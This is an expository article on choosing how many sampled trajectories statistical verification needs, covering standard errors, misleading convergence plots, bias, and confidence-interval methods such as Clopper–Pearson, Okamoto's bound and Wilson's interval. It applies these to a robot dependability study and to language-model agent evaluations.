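# How many sampled trajectories probabilistic verification needs, and why a stable result may still be wrong

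## What is estimated when a system is verified by sampling

Verification by sampling measures how dependable a system is when nobody can derive its behaviour from its design. Engineers run the system repeatedly, record what happens, and use the records to calculate an average or a probability, such as the probability of finishing without a crash. Robot developers use this method, as do testers of language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task by calling software tools. Any finite number of runs gives only an estimate, so engineers need to know how many runs will make it reliable enough to use.

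In *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, Dong, Zhao and Huang (2021) gradually raised the number of runs of a robot to 500 and found their results insensitive to the number from about 300 upwards. They used 300 runs in their later experiments without computing a margin of error. Concluding from stable results that 300 runs are enough assumes that an estimate that hardly moves is near its limit, and that this limit is the system's true dependability. Dong, Zhao and Huang followed at least part of this reasoning. Whether 300 runs are enough depends on what the runs estimate.

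### The robot and its trajectories

The robot is a small wheeled machine that must reach a goal area without hitting fixed or moving obstacles. A laser scanner measures distances up to 3.15 metres, and a neural network converts the readings into a forward speed and a turning speed. This network is the policy, the rule the robot uses to choose its actions. The environment is everything the robot moves in and reacts to, which here includes the noise in its sensor readings.

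A trajectory is one recorded run from start to end, a sequence of states and actions. "Episode" and "rollout" are other words for it, according to OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introduction to reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). The same chapter gives the probability that a policy π produces a particular trajectory:

P(trajectory) = ρ₀(s₀) × the product over all steps t of P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × π(aₜ | sₜ)

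Here ρ₀(s₀) is the probability of the starting state. At each step the policy picks action aₜ in state sₜ with probability π(aₜ | sₜ), and the environment then moves to state sₜ₊₁ with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). Chance can enter through the starting state, the environment or the policy. The policy that Dong and colleagues tested is deterministic, so the same readings always produce the same speeds, and any variation between its trajectories comes from outside the network.

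A success rate therefore describes a policy in a specified environment. With noisier sensors, the same network follows different trajectories and generally has a different probability of crashing. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) first fixes a distribution over real-world environments, then defines the quantity to be estimated as the policy's mean score over that distribution.

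Much the same vocabulary applies to language-model agents. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, each attempt at a task is a trial, the complete record of a trial is a transcript or trajectory, and the outcome is the state of the environment at the end. An agent that books flights may finish with a message confirming the booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Agents behave differently from one trial to the next, so testers often measure the proportion of trials that succeed. The UK's AI Security Institute treats the average pass rate as one of the key statistics in its pre-release tests of models.

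### From a trajectory to a yes, a no or a number

A property is a precisely defined question that can be answered from each trajectory, such as "Did the robot reach the goal without a crash?" If yes is recorded as 1 and no as 0, the share of ones in the sample estimates the probability of success.

Other properties concern a quantity calculated for each trajectory. Dong and colleagues sort the robot's states by its distance from the nearest obstacle. More than three metres is negligible risk, two to three metres is risk level one, one to two metres is level two, and so on up to a crash. They give each level short of a crash a number for how far it deviates from a route of negligible risk, and add these numbers along the trajectory. If levels one and two count 1 and 2 (values chosen here for illustration), a robot that passes through negligible risk, level one, level two, level one and negligible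 risk again has a total deviation of 0 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 4. The average of these totals over many trajectories estimates the expected deviation.

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) treats every property as the expected value of some quantity computed from a run. A probability is the case in which that quantity is always 0 or 1. Other quantities, such as accumulated totals, may have no known upper limit, which makes statistical guarantees much harder to obtain.

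A single property rarely captures what people want from a robot. A policy that drives in circles for ever may never crash, and it is useless. Dong and colleagues therefore define several dependability properties, of which three matter most here:

- Safety is the probability that the robot completes its mission without a crash.
- Robustness is the probability that the robot, having got into a critical situation, still recovers and completes the mission.
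- Resilience measures how little the robot strays from a route of negligible risk over a mission that it completes, on a scale where higher is better.

The exact formulas for robustness and resilience affect how many trajectories each one needs, and come later.

Even for one property, small changes in wording change the number being estimated. An agent that succeeds in 75% of single trials succeeds in all three of three trials only about 42% of the time, since 0.75³ ≈ 0.42. Anthropic uses this example to distinguish two common measures. Both figures are legitimate, so the evaluator has to decide which one is the target quantity (the number they want to know), and should do so before the first run.

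### Two routes from the same recordings

The direct method is to count the sampled trajectories that have the property and divide by the total, which gives an estimate of the property's probability. Computer scientists call this statistical model checking. It requires no knowledge of the policy's internals, but it does require a system or model that can be run. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a version by Gros and colleagues for Racetrack, a simplified driving problem in which a car must reach a goal without hitting a wall. The neural network picks each action, an executable model of the problem computes the result, and the checker counts the runs that satisfy the property. An ordinary success rate in a robotics paper is calculated the same way.

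The other approach fits a Markov chain to the recorded data. A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another, where the next state depends only on the present one. To estimate these probabilities, Dong and colleagues assign every recorded state to one of their risk levels, count how often the robot moved from each level to each other level, and divide each count by the total number of moves out of the starting level. They then analyze the fitted chain with PRISM, a program for probabilistic model checking, which computes the exact probability that a property holds in a given probabilistic model.

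A small invented example shows both routes at work. Suppose that 300 trajectories all start clear of obstacles, and that 270 end at the goal and 30 in a crash. Counting gives a safety of 270/300 = 0.9. For the chain, let the robot be either "clear" or "close", and record only the changes. Suppose the recordings contain 450 departures from clear, of which 270 lead to the goal and 180 to close. Of the 180 departures from close, 150 lead back to clear and 30 to a crash. The fitted probabilities are then 3/5 and 2/5 out of clear, and 5/6 and 1/6 out of close. Write c for the probability of an eventual crash from clear and d for the same probability from close:

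c = (2/5) × d
d = 1/6 + (5/6) × c

The solution is c = 1/10 and d = 1/4, so safety is again 0.9. Counting could give a different value for d, because the chain treats every visit to "close" the same, whatever happened before it.

"Exact" in probabilistic model checking describes how such equations are solved. The probabilities in them are still estimated from a limited number of trajectories, so the fitted chain also has sampling error.

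Learning a chain from the sampled runs has some advantages over counting outcomes directly. Counting needs runs that end, but some questions are about what eventually happens, with no time limit. A chain lets us calculate the answers to these. It can also include knowledge from other sources, such as an engineering analysis of hazards. However, *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) found direct counting significantly more accurate. It compared the methods' errors on benchmark systems whose true probabilities could be computed, giving each method the same time, from 30 seconds to 30 minutes. Learned chains did well when the system had few states, but for some larger systems their estimates deviated considerably from the true probabilities.

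That result does not apply directly to the robot, since the algorithms that Wang and colleagues tested also had to learn which states the chain should have, whereas Dong and colleagues fixed the states in advance. Still, it means that using a fitted chain requires a reason other than accuracy. Wang and colleagues had such a reason for a water-purification plant, because they could observe it for a long time but could not restart it repeatedly.

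### The standard error

If 270 of 300 trajectories succeed, the estimated success rate is 0.9. Another 300 trajectories of the same policy in the same environment might give 0.88 or 0.91. The sampling error is the difference between an estimate and its long-run value, which is the number it would approach if the runs continued forever. Nobody can observe this error directly, but its typical size is easy to calculate.

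A single yes-or-no outcome with success probability p has variance p(1 − p). Variances of independent outcomes add up, so the number of successes in n trajectories has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

In the example, substituting the observed 0.9 for the unknown p gives √(0.9 × 0.1/300) = √0.0003 ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points. The same rule applies to an average, such as the average total deviation, with the standard deviation of the individual totals divided by √n.

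The error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many trajectories. To reduce the error from 1.7 points to about 0.87, the evaluator needs 1,200 runs, and halving it again takes 4,800. Independent errors partly cancel, so four times as many runs produce only about twice the total deviation from the expected count, which the evaluator then divides by four times as many runs.

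*RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robots, shows the same law at small sample sizes. Near a success rate of 0.9, it gives a 95% margin of about ±19 percentage points with 10 episodes and about ±6 with 100. Ten times as many episodes cut the margin by a factor of about three, roughly √10.

For this reason, a percentage is hard to interpret without the number of runs. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives the example of a robot that succeeds in 15 of 18 attempts, or 83.3%. By the formula, the standard error is almost 9 percentage points, whereas with 300 runs it would be about 2. In late 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found error bars "noticeably absent" from traditional question-and-answer tests of language models.

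*Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), a robotics study, runs 300 episodes for each task in one of its benchmarks and estimates the standard error by drawing 10,000 samples, with replacement, from the recorded outcomes. For a plain proportion, this gives almost the same number as the usual standard-error formula. Both calculations assume that the trajectories are independent, an assumption that *Memory Without Curation* (2026), another robotics study, states explicitly.

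### Confidence intervals, coverage and bias

To turn a standard error into a confidence interval, an evaluator goes a fixed number of standard errors to either side of the estimate. For a 95% interval the number is usually 1.96, so an estimate of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.017 gives an interval from about 0.866 to 0.934. The 95% describes the method. If the evaluator repeated the sampling many times, with 300 new trajectories each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the long-run value. The share that actually contain it is the method's coverage.

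An interval's actual coverage can differ from its stated coverage. Budde and colleagues call a method sound if its coverage never falls below the stated level, whatever the true probability. The textbook interval just computed does not meet this standard. When they calculated its coverage for samples of 50 at a stated level of 90%, it was below 90% for many true probabilities. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated from the exact probability of each possible count of successes, is sound. For 270 successes in 300 it runs from 0.860 to 0.932, close to the textbook interval, so the choice of method hardly matters in this example.

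To be useful, an interval must be narrow as well as likely to contain the true probability. The interval from 0 to 1 always contains it, as *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* points out, but is worthless because it is so wide.

All of this concerns the distance between an estimate and its own long-run value. Bias is the distance between that long-run value and the target quantity:

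estimate − target = (estimate − long-run value) + (long-run value − target)

The error in an estimate is the sum of the sampling error, which is the estimate minus its long-run value, and the bias, which is the long-run value minus the target. Suppose the long-run value is 0.90 and the target is 0.84. Increasing the sample from 300 trajectories to 4,800 reduces the standard error from 0.017 to about 0.004, but the bias stays at 0.06. The larger sample therefore makes the confidence interval less likely to contain the target. The interval would occasionally include 0.84 with 300 trajectories and almost never with 4,800, although it would still contain the long-run value as often as before.

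An estimate is stable when more trajectories hardly change it, and correct when it is close to the target quantity. A stable estimate can still be wrong by the full bias of the procedure that produced it, and more trajectories from the same procedure will not remove or reveal that error.

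## What a flat convergence plot shows

Before studying how training and sensor noise affect the robot's dependability, Dong and colleagues checked how much their results depended on the number of trajectories. For one trained policy and one noise level, they gradually raised the number of trajectories to 500 and recalculated four properties as the sample grew: safety, robustness, resilience and detection (how soon the robot gets into a critical situation after the noise begins). A convergence plot graphs such estimates against the number of trajectories.

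Dong and colleagues describe all four properties as stable. They found the same overall pattern in other settings, so they used 300 trajectories in their later analyses.

They do not claim that 300 trajectories would be enough for another robot. They also acknowledge that they calculated no confidence interval, although a published method for chains like theirs would have given one and could have determined the sample size. Instead, they chose a number "sufficiently large to show a converging trend".

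Written out in full, the argument from that trend to a sample of 300 is:

1. The estimates hardly moved after 300 trajectories.
2. An estimate that hardly moves is near its limit.
3. The limit is the system's true dependability.

Therefore, 300 trajectories are enough.

Dong and colleagues report (1). They do not argue for (3), which is false whenever the sampling procedure is biased. But their choice of sample size relies on something like (2), which can fail even without bias because a running average can flatten long before it is accurate.

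### Why running averages flatten

Suppose that an engineer counts successes directly. When trajectory number N arrives, the new average is the old one plus a correction:

new average = old average + (new outcome − old average)/N

The curve has to flatten because each new trajectory's correction to the success rate is divided by N, the total number of trajectories, whether the new one succeeds or crashes. If the success rate is 0.9 after 10 trajectories, a crash in the next one lowers it by 0.9/11, or about 8 percentage points. If the rate is 0.9 after 300 trajectories, a crash lowers it by only 0.3 points, and a success raises it by about 0.03.

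The error in a running average is typically much larger than its latest step. At trajectory N, the typical step is about s/N, where s is the standard deviation of a single outcome, while the typical error is s/√N, or about √N times the step. For a success probability of 0.9, s is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, so at 500 trajectories the typical step is 0.06 percentage points and the typical error is 1.3 points, about 22 times as large. The idea that small steps mean a nearby limit probably comes from other kinds of calculation. If each step is half as long as the one before, for example, the distance still to go equals the length of the last step, so small steps do mean that the answer is close.

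### The visible change and the remaining error

Readers of a convergence plot look at more than one step at a time, such as the change as the sample grows from 300 to 500 trajectories. Let M(n) be the average of the first n outcomes and M(N) the average after the sample grows to N. Assume that the trajectories are independent and that their outcomes have long-run mean μ and standard deviation s. Then M(n) has variance s²/n and M(N) has variance s²/N.

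The averages have n trajectories in common, so they tend to err in the same direction. Their covariance measures this tendency. Each shared trajectory has weight 1/n in one average and 1/N in the other, and so contributes s²/(nN). With n shared trajectories, the covariance is s²/N. It follows that

variance of M(N) − M(n) = s²/n + s²/N − 2s²/N = s²(1/n − 1/N)

typical change from n to N = s × √(1/n − 1/N)

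where "typical" means one standard deviation. For p = 0.9, the typical change from 300 to 500 trajectories is 0.3 × √(1/300 − 1/500) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 points. The typical error left at 500 is 0.3/√500 ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 points. More movement is still to come, if sampling continued forever, than the engineer has seen since trajectory 300.

A small change might still be good news if it tended to go with a small remaining error. To check, take the covariance of the change M(N) − M(n) with the remaining error M(N) − μ. This is the variance of M(N) minus the covariance of M(n) and M(N):

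s²/N − s²/N = 0

The change in the estimated success rate between 300 and 500 trajectories is uncorrelated with the error that remains at 500. With hundreds of trajectories and a success rate not too close to 0 or 1, the two are also approximately jointly normal, so they are nearly independent. A flat curve between 300 and 500 is therefore almost no evidence that the estimate at 500 is close to its limit.

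Suppose the estimated probability of avoiding a crash is 0.900 at both 300 and 500 trajectories. The 95% interval at 500 runs from about 0.874 to 0.926, so the crash probability could plausibly be from 7.4% to 12.6%. The interval at 500 would be the same if the estimate had risen to 0.900 from 0.880 at 300.

Extending the curve further helps to judge the early estimate. The table gives the typical change since trajectory 300 and the typical remaining error, again for p = 0.9.

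| Sample extended to | Typical change since 300 (points) | Typical error left (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 600 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1,200 | 1.5 | 0.87 |
| 4,800 | 1.7 | 0.43 |

The two are equal at 600, as they are whenever the sample doubles, because both formulas give s/√(2n) when N = 2n. By 4,800 trajectories, the curve has made most of its movement. If it is still where it was at 300, the estimate at 300 was close to the limit. So (2) is a reasonable rule for an early estimate when the curve continues far beyond it, but 500 trajectories is not far beyond 300.

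Even the long curve would justify only that one sample of 300 trajectories. Dong and colleagues also studied other policies and noise levels, and each of those samples has its own sampling error. At a success rate of 0.9, the standard error is about 1.7 points. The difference between two noise levels, each with its own 300 trajectories, has a standard error of √2 × 1.7, or about 2.4 points, so differences of less than about 5 points could easily be chance. The broad trends, such as safety and robustness falling as the noise increases, may well be larger than that, but small changes between neighbouring points on the curves are much harder to interpret without confidence intervals.

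The derivation is for a plain average, but their four values come from a fitted chain. In large samples, small fluctuations in such values behave approximately like those of an average, with a different s for each property, so the comparison between visible change and remaining error still applies.

Shared data can make other measures of convergence look good too. In *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2024) estimated the reliability of an underwater robot that docks in a cage, and the estimate converged as they tested up to 500 starting states. They also compared the distribution of starting states at intervals of 50 samples, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The divergence approached zero, which they took as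 a sign that their sampling gives a reliable estimate of safety.

If each distribution includes all the samples so far, the divergence curve must fall in the long run, even if the samples represent the robot's real starting states badly. The distribution after 500 samples gives every state at least 450/500 of the share it had after 450, so the divergence from the earlier distribution to the later one cannot exceed ln(500/450) ≈ 0.105, whatever the last 50 samples contain. Between 50 and 100 samples, the limit is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

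### "Run until it stabilises" in simulation research

Researchers who simulate people and societies have the same problem, and some recommend running a simulation until its results are stable. Ritter, Schoelles and colleagues (2011), in *Determining the Number of Simulation Runs*, recommend this for cognitive models, which are programs that imitate people performing mental tasks. They argue that such a program is a theory, so its users should find out what it predicts rather than settle for a small sample of its behaviour.

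They had good reason to ask for more runs. They surveyed 33 papers from a 2004 conference on cognitive modelling and found that more than a third did not report the number of model runs. Several others used 20 runs or fewer. The only reasons any paper gave for its number were to match the number of human subjects and to provide "stable performance".

Their own example is a model of a person who repeatedly subtracts a number from a running total for four minutes. The first run made 61 subtraction attempts. The average number of attempts was 54.86 after 22 runs and about 54.4 after 100, a change of roughly 0.5. This is consistent with the formula above, which, with their estimate of 3.6 for the standard deviation, gives a typical change of 0.7 between those two points and a typical error of 0.36 after 100 runs.

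Ritter and colleagues suggest that modellers could keep adding runs until the changes in the mean and standard deviation become "negligible", which depends on the size of the differences the modeller cares about. They also calculate the standard error, and find that estimating the average number of attempts to within ±0.5 with 95% confidence takes 199 runs, about twice as many as their plot contains. This calculation makes their advice sound because it gives "stable" a definite meaning.

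The argument is also easier in their setting because a cognitive modeller wants to know what the model predicts. The limit of the running average is that prediction, so (3) holds by definition. It doesn't hold by definition when a robot tester samples from a simulator, because the tester usually wants to know about a real robot.

Byrne, in *How Many Times Should a Stochastic Model Be Run?*, describes a stricter form of the same approach, in which sampling continues until additional runs change the mean by no more than a small threshold. He considers this practical only when runs take extremely little computation, and cites a study by Teo, John and Blackmon that used more than 20,000. With a success rate near 0.9 and about 900 trajectories, one more can move the estimate by at most 0.1 percentage points, but the typical error is still 1 point. Reducing that error to 0.1 points takes 90,000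 trajectories. A loose threshold therefore stops the sampling before the error is as small as the threshold, and tightening it can require an enormous number of runs. Byrne proposes choosing the width of the confidence interval instead.

Written convergence criteria are easier to check than a judgement made by eye, because another researcher can apply the same criterion to the result. Ronchi, Reneke and Peacock observed that the number of runs in building evacuation simulations was left to the user's qualitative judgement, and they offered convergence criteria as a simple quantitative method. But these criteria limit how much successive estimates may differ, and the user has to work out separately how much error that allows.

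In *Statistical Model Checking of NetLogo Models*, Pangallo, Giachini and Vandin (2025) criticise rules of thumb for the number of runs in agent-based models, which simulate many interacting individuals. Their program instead starts with 20 runs by default, calculates a confidence interval for each quantity of interest, and automatically adds runs wherever the interval is wider than the user allows.

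They tried the program on a model of the population of north-eastern Arizona between the years 800 and 1350. Earlier studies had compared the historical record with a single run, or with the average of 15 runs. The program needed only 20 runs for periods when the population was stable, but up to 600 for the most uncertain periods, because their outcomes varied more from run to run. A fixed number such as 300 would have been too small for some periods and more than necessary for others.

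### What the plot is good for

An engineer who knows how much a running average should move can still use a convergence plot to check the sampling.

Programming errors often produce a sudden bend in the plot. Suppose a simulator hangs after 250 trajectories and the software records every later one as a failure. A success rate of 0.9 then falls to 0.45 by trajectory 500. The drop is obvious on the plot but can't be seen from the final percentage alone.

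Drift, a gradual or sudden change in the system during testing, moves the running average less. A robot's wheels may wear, or a provider may update the language model behind an agent. If the probability of success is 0.95 for the first 250 trajectories and 0.85 for the next 250, the running average falls from about 0.95 to 0.90. With a constant probability of 0.9, the typical change over the second 250 trajectories would be 1.3 points, so a fall of 5 points is strong evidence that something changed.

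A curve can also be too flat because the simulator is repeating trajectories. Dong and colleagues' policy is deterministic, so in a simulator all variation between trajectories comes from the random numbers that control the noise and the surroundings. If a mistake in the code restarts the same sequence of random numbers every 100 trajectories, every later hundred repeats the first. The running average at 200, 300, 400 and 500 then equals the average at 100 to the last decimal place. The plot looks perfectly converged, but it contains only 100 different trajectories.

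The plot is useful for showing that a very small sample is unreliable. With a success probability of 0.9, the estimate after 10 trajectories is typically off by 9.5 percentage points, and the left-hand end of the curve usually swings enough to make this obvious. A steady curve later on is weaker evidence that the estimate is accurate, and the curve can also be flat because a rare type of failure has not yet occurred.

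### Separate batches and resampling

Seeing the sampling error requires comparing samples that share no trajectories. The simplest way to get them is to divide the recording into batches. In this invented example, an engineer divides 500 trajectories into five batches of 100. The running rate and its 95% interval after each batch use all the trajectories so far.

| Trajectories | Successes in batch | Batch rate | Running rate | 95% interval for running rate |
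|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 93 | 0.93 | 0.930 | 0.880–0.980 |
| 101–200 | 88 | 0.88 | 0.905 | 0.864–0.946 |
| 201–300 | 91 | 0.91 | 0.907 | 0.874–0.940 |
| 301–400 | 86 | 0.86 | 0.895 | 0.865–0.925 |
| 401–500 | 92 | 0.92 | 0.900 | 0.874–0.926 |

From 300 trajectories onwards, the running rate stays between 0.895 and 0.907. On a graph ten centimetres high with an axis from 0 to 1, this range spans about one millimetre. The batch rates from the same data range from 0.86 to 0.93.

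The standard deviation of the batches, 2.9 points, also estimates the typical error of a sample of 100 trajectories. Dividing it by √5 gives 1.3 points for all 500 trajectories, which matches the standard error formula. Five batches show the spread only roughly, but many small batches would be unsuitable for properties such as robustness, which depends on trajectories that reach a critical situation.

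Resampling avoids this problem. For a sample size of 300, a computer draws 300 trajectories at random from the 500 recorded ones, putting each back before drawing the next, and calculates the estimate. It repeats this several thousand times and marks the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Repeating the process for sample sizes of 50, 100, 200 and so on up to 500 produces a band around the running estimate. The band's width at each n shows how much the estimate would vary between samples of that size.

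Putting each trajectory back before drawing the next matters because shuffling the trajectories instead would not show the error that remains at 500. If engineers shuffle the 500 trajectories many times and plot a running average for each order, all the curves meet at 500, because by then they contain the same trajectories. Their spread at any earlier n is approximately s × √(1/n − 1/500), the same formula as before, so it shows only the movement up to 500.

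The method also works for the fitted chain. Dong and colleagues used five risk levels, including negligible risk and a crash, so the chain is small and quick to solve. For each resample, the computer would recount the moves between risk levels, refit the chain and recalculate all four properties. Each resample should draw whole trajectories rather than individual moves, because moves within a trajectory may depend on each other. The 500 trajectories behind the original plot would have been enough to put a band around every curve without running the robot again.

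## Choosing the number of trajectories in advance

Batches and resampling measure the error of an existing sample. Someone still planning a test knows roughly how much error they can accept and wants to know how many trajectories to record.

Any two of the number of trajectories (n), the tolerated error (ε) and the confidence (1 − δ) determine the third. The tolerated error is the largest acceptable distance between the estimate and its long-run value. The confidence is the share of repetitions in which the estimate should be that close, so δ is the allowed chance of a larger error. Dong and colleagues fixed n at 300 without specifying the other two, but readers can still calculate the error that 300 trajectories guarantee at a given confidence.

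### A formula for any true probability

In 1959 Okamoto proved an inequality that gives a sample size even when the true probability p is unknown. Hoeffding later extended it to any outcome with known limits, which is why many authors call it Hoeffding's bound. The inequality requires only that the trajectories are independent and have the same p.

Let the surplus be the number of successes minus the expected number, np. The estimated success rate is too high by at least ε when the surplus is at least nε. For any positive number t, this is the same event as exp(t × surplus) being at least exp(tnε). A quantity that is never negative reaches a threshold with a probability of at most its mean divided by the threshold, so

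P(surplus ≥ nε) ≤ mean of exp(t × surplus) / exp(tnε)

Because the trajectories are independent, the mean on the right is a product of n equal factors, one for each trajectory. Each factor is at most exp(t²/8). The 8 comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4. Hence

P(surplus ≥ nε) ≤ exp(nt²/8 − tnε)

The right-hand side is smallest at t = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same argument limits the chance that the estimate is too low by ε or more. Allowing δ/2 for each direction gives δ = 2 × exp(−2nε²), or

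n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. With n = 300, the tolerated error is √(3.69/600) ≈ 0.078, so 300 trajectories give an estimate within 7.8 percentage points of the true probability with at least 95% confidence. For a tolerated error of 5 points, the same 300 trajectories guarantee only about 55% confidence.

Increasing precision takes far more trajectories than increasing confidence. Halving ε takes four times as many, as with the standard error, whereas going from 95% to 99% confidence takes only 44% more, because δ appears inside a logarithm. For the same reason, covering several properties at once takes relatively few extra trajectories. For 95% confidence that four intervals are all correct, an engineer can set δ to 0.0125 for each, which raises n by 38%.

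### The exact interval

Okamoto's formula gives a larger sample than necessary because it uses the largest possible variance. Rounding up in the derivation makes it conservative even when p is 0.5, where the variance is largest. The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids both problems by using the exact probability of each count.

Suppose that k of n trajectories succeed. The lower limit is the value of p at which k or more successes would have probability δ/2, and the upper limit is the value at which k or fewer would. For 270 successes in 300, a robot with a true success rate of 0.860 would do at least this well 2.5% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.932 would do this badly or worse 2.5% of the time. Those are the two ends of the 95% interval. Statistical software finds them as quantiles of the beta distribution:

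lower limit = the δ/2 quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1)
upper limit = the 1 − δ/2 quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

This interval is sound because it misses the true p with probability at most δ. Its lower limit is above p only if the count is so high that a count at least that high has a probability below δ/2. The chance of getting any such count is at most δ/2, and the same bound applies to the upper limit falling below p.

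Budde and colleagues report that estimating a probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes 18,445 trajectories with Okamoto's formula and at most 9,701 with the Clopper–Pearson interval. The maximum of 9,701 applies when the observed success rate is one half. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) had shown that the interval needs the most trajectories at this rate and fewer further from it.

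The table gives approximate sample sizes for 95% confidence. The last three columns give the sample size at which the exact interval is 2ε wide, if the success rate in the sample equals the true probability.

| Tolerated error (points) | Okamoto, any probability | Exact, true probability 0.5 | Exact, 0.9 | Exact, 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 738 | 400 | 160 | 44 |
| 2 | 4,612 | 2,450 | 910 | 160 |
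| 1 | 18,445 | 9,700 | 3,560 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 73,778 | 38,600 | 14,000 | 1,740 |

At a success rate of 0.9, 300 trajectories give an error of about 3.6 points, less than half the 7.8 points that Okamoto's formula gives.

In the column for 0.99, an error of one percentage point is as large as the failure probability itself, so the small sample sizes there are less adequate than they look. If a robot crashes in 3 of 300 runs, the exact interval for its crash probability is about 0.2% to 2.9%, a factor of 14. The entry of 44 is of almost no practical use because a sample that small usually contains no failures, and that case needs separate treatment.

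Before the test, nobody knows which column applies. Planning for 0.5 is always safe. Budde and colleagues also mention sampling in two steps, which can take fewer trajectories and uses part of δ for a rough first estimate. Suppose an engineer wants 2 points of error, and 180 of 200 pilot trajectories succeed. The exact 99% interval for the pilot runs from about 0.83 to 0.95. At 0.83, the value in that range closest to 0.5, a 96% interval with 2 points of error takes about 1,520 new trajectories. Together, the two steps use the full δ of 5% (1% and then 4%) and about 1,720 trajectories, compared with 2,450 for the worst case. The engineer computes the second sample size once, before the second step begins. Recomputing an interval after every run until it looks narrow enough is a different procedure with its own problems.

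### Why the textbook interval fails near 0 and 1

A planner could also use the textbook interval. At p = 0.5, it requires 9,604 trajectories for a margin of error of one percentage point, almost the same number as the exact interval. However, when p is near 0 or 1, its coverage can be far below the stated level.

Budde and colleagues calculated coverage without simulation. With n trajectories there are only n + 1 possible counts of successes, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of each. For each count they checked whether the interval contains the true p, then added up the probabilities of the counts where it does.

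By the same calculation, with 300 trajectories and a true safety of 0.99, the textbook 95% interval contains the true value only about 80% of the time. Such a sample contains three crashes on average. If there is only one, which has a probability of about 15%, the estimate is 0.9967 and the interval runs from 0.9901 to 1.0032, so it misses 0.99 and includes impossible values above 1. If there are none, which has a probability of about 5%, the interval shrinks to the single point 1. Samples with nine or more crashes also produce an interval that misses 0.99, but they occur only 0.4% of the time.

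When a sample has few crashes, the estimate is too high, and the standard error is too small because it is calculated from that estimate. So nearly all of the wrong intervals in this example overstate the robot's safety. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains 0.99 whenever the sample has seven crashes or fewer, so its coverage is about 99%.

The textbook interval is less reliable with smaller samples. With the 50 runs and stated level of 90% that Budde and colleagues used, its coverage at a true probability of 0.99 is only 39%, since most samples contain no failure. Okamoto's interval had coverage above 98% for every true probability, so it is sound but much wider than necessary. At a safety of 0.9, 300 trajectories contain around 30 crashes, and the textbook interval's shortfall in coverage nearly disappears.

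### What verification tools use

Many engineers use their software's default interval. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of statistical model checkers, using published descriptions and, for five tools, a current version or its documentation from 2024 or earlier.

Eight of the tools could compute an interval for a given number of runs, and five used a sound method. UPPAAL SMC and COSMOS used Clopper–Pearson, while C-SMC, Plasma Lab and the version of MODES at the time used Okamoto's bound. Of the other three, SBIP used the textbook interval, PRISM used a close variant of it, and FIG used the Wilson interval described below. Dong and colleagues used PRISM to solve their fitted chain, which involves no sampling interval.

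The results were worse for tools that accept a tolerated error and choose the number of runs themselves. Only two of ten, Plasma Lab and SBIP, were sound, and both used Okamoto's formula. Six of the others recomputed an interval as they sampled and stopped once it was narrow enough. Budde and colleagues implemented their recommendations in MODES and changed its defaults to Clopper–Pearson. When one of these tools reports 95% confidence, the actual confidence may therefore be rather lower, depending on the tool and on how close the probability is to 0 or 1.

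### The dispute over error bars for language models

Testers of language models have argued about the same textbook interval. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent outcomes is approximately normal. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* gives the corresponding interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average.

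Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many evaluations are now too small for this method. They accept it for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but specialised tests often have only tens or hundreds. They simulated test results for true success rates drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

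They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The textbook method takes the standard error at the observed success rate. Wilson's keeps every value of p whose own standard error, multiplied by 1.96, is at least as large as its distance from the observed rate. With z = 1.96 and an observed rate r, its limits are

[r + z²/(2n) ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Wilson's method moves the interval towards 50% and keeps it between 0% and 100%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model identifies 88% of 30 cases. The textbook interval runs from 76.3% to 99.6%, and Wilson's from 71.9% to 95.5%. For a score of 180 out of 180, *LatentMD* (2026) reports a Wilson interval from 97.9% to 100%, where the textbook interval would be 100% to 100%.

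Bowyer and colleagues accept that the textbook interval works well enough when its assumptions hold, but they argue that it is hard to know in advance whether a sample is large enough, and that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse in large samples. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, agrees with them about small samples and considers normal approximations unrealistic for the custom test sets that developers build with limited resources. The case against the textbook interval is strong for very small samples and for success rates near 0 or 1. The choice matters little for a moderate success rate and a hundred independent items. With 50 successes in 100, for example, the textbook interval runs from 40.2% to 59.8% and Wilson's from 40.4% to 59.6%.

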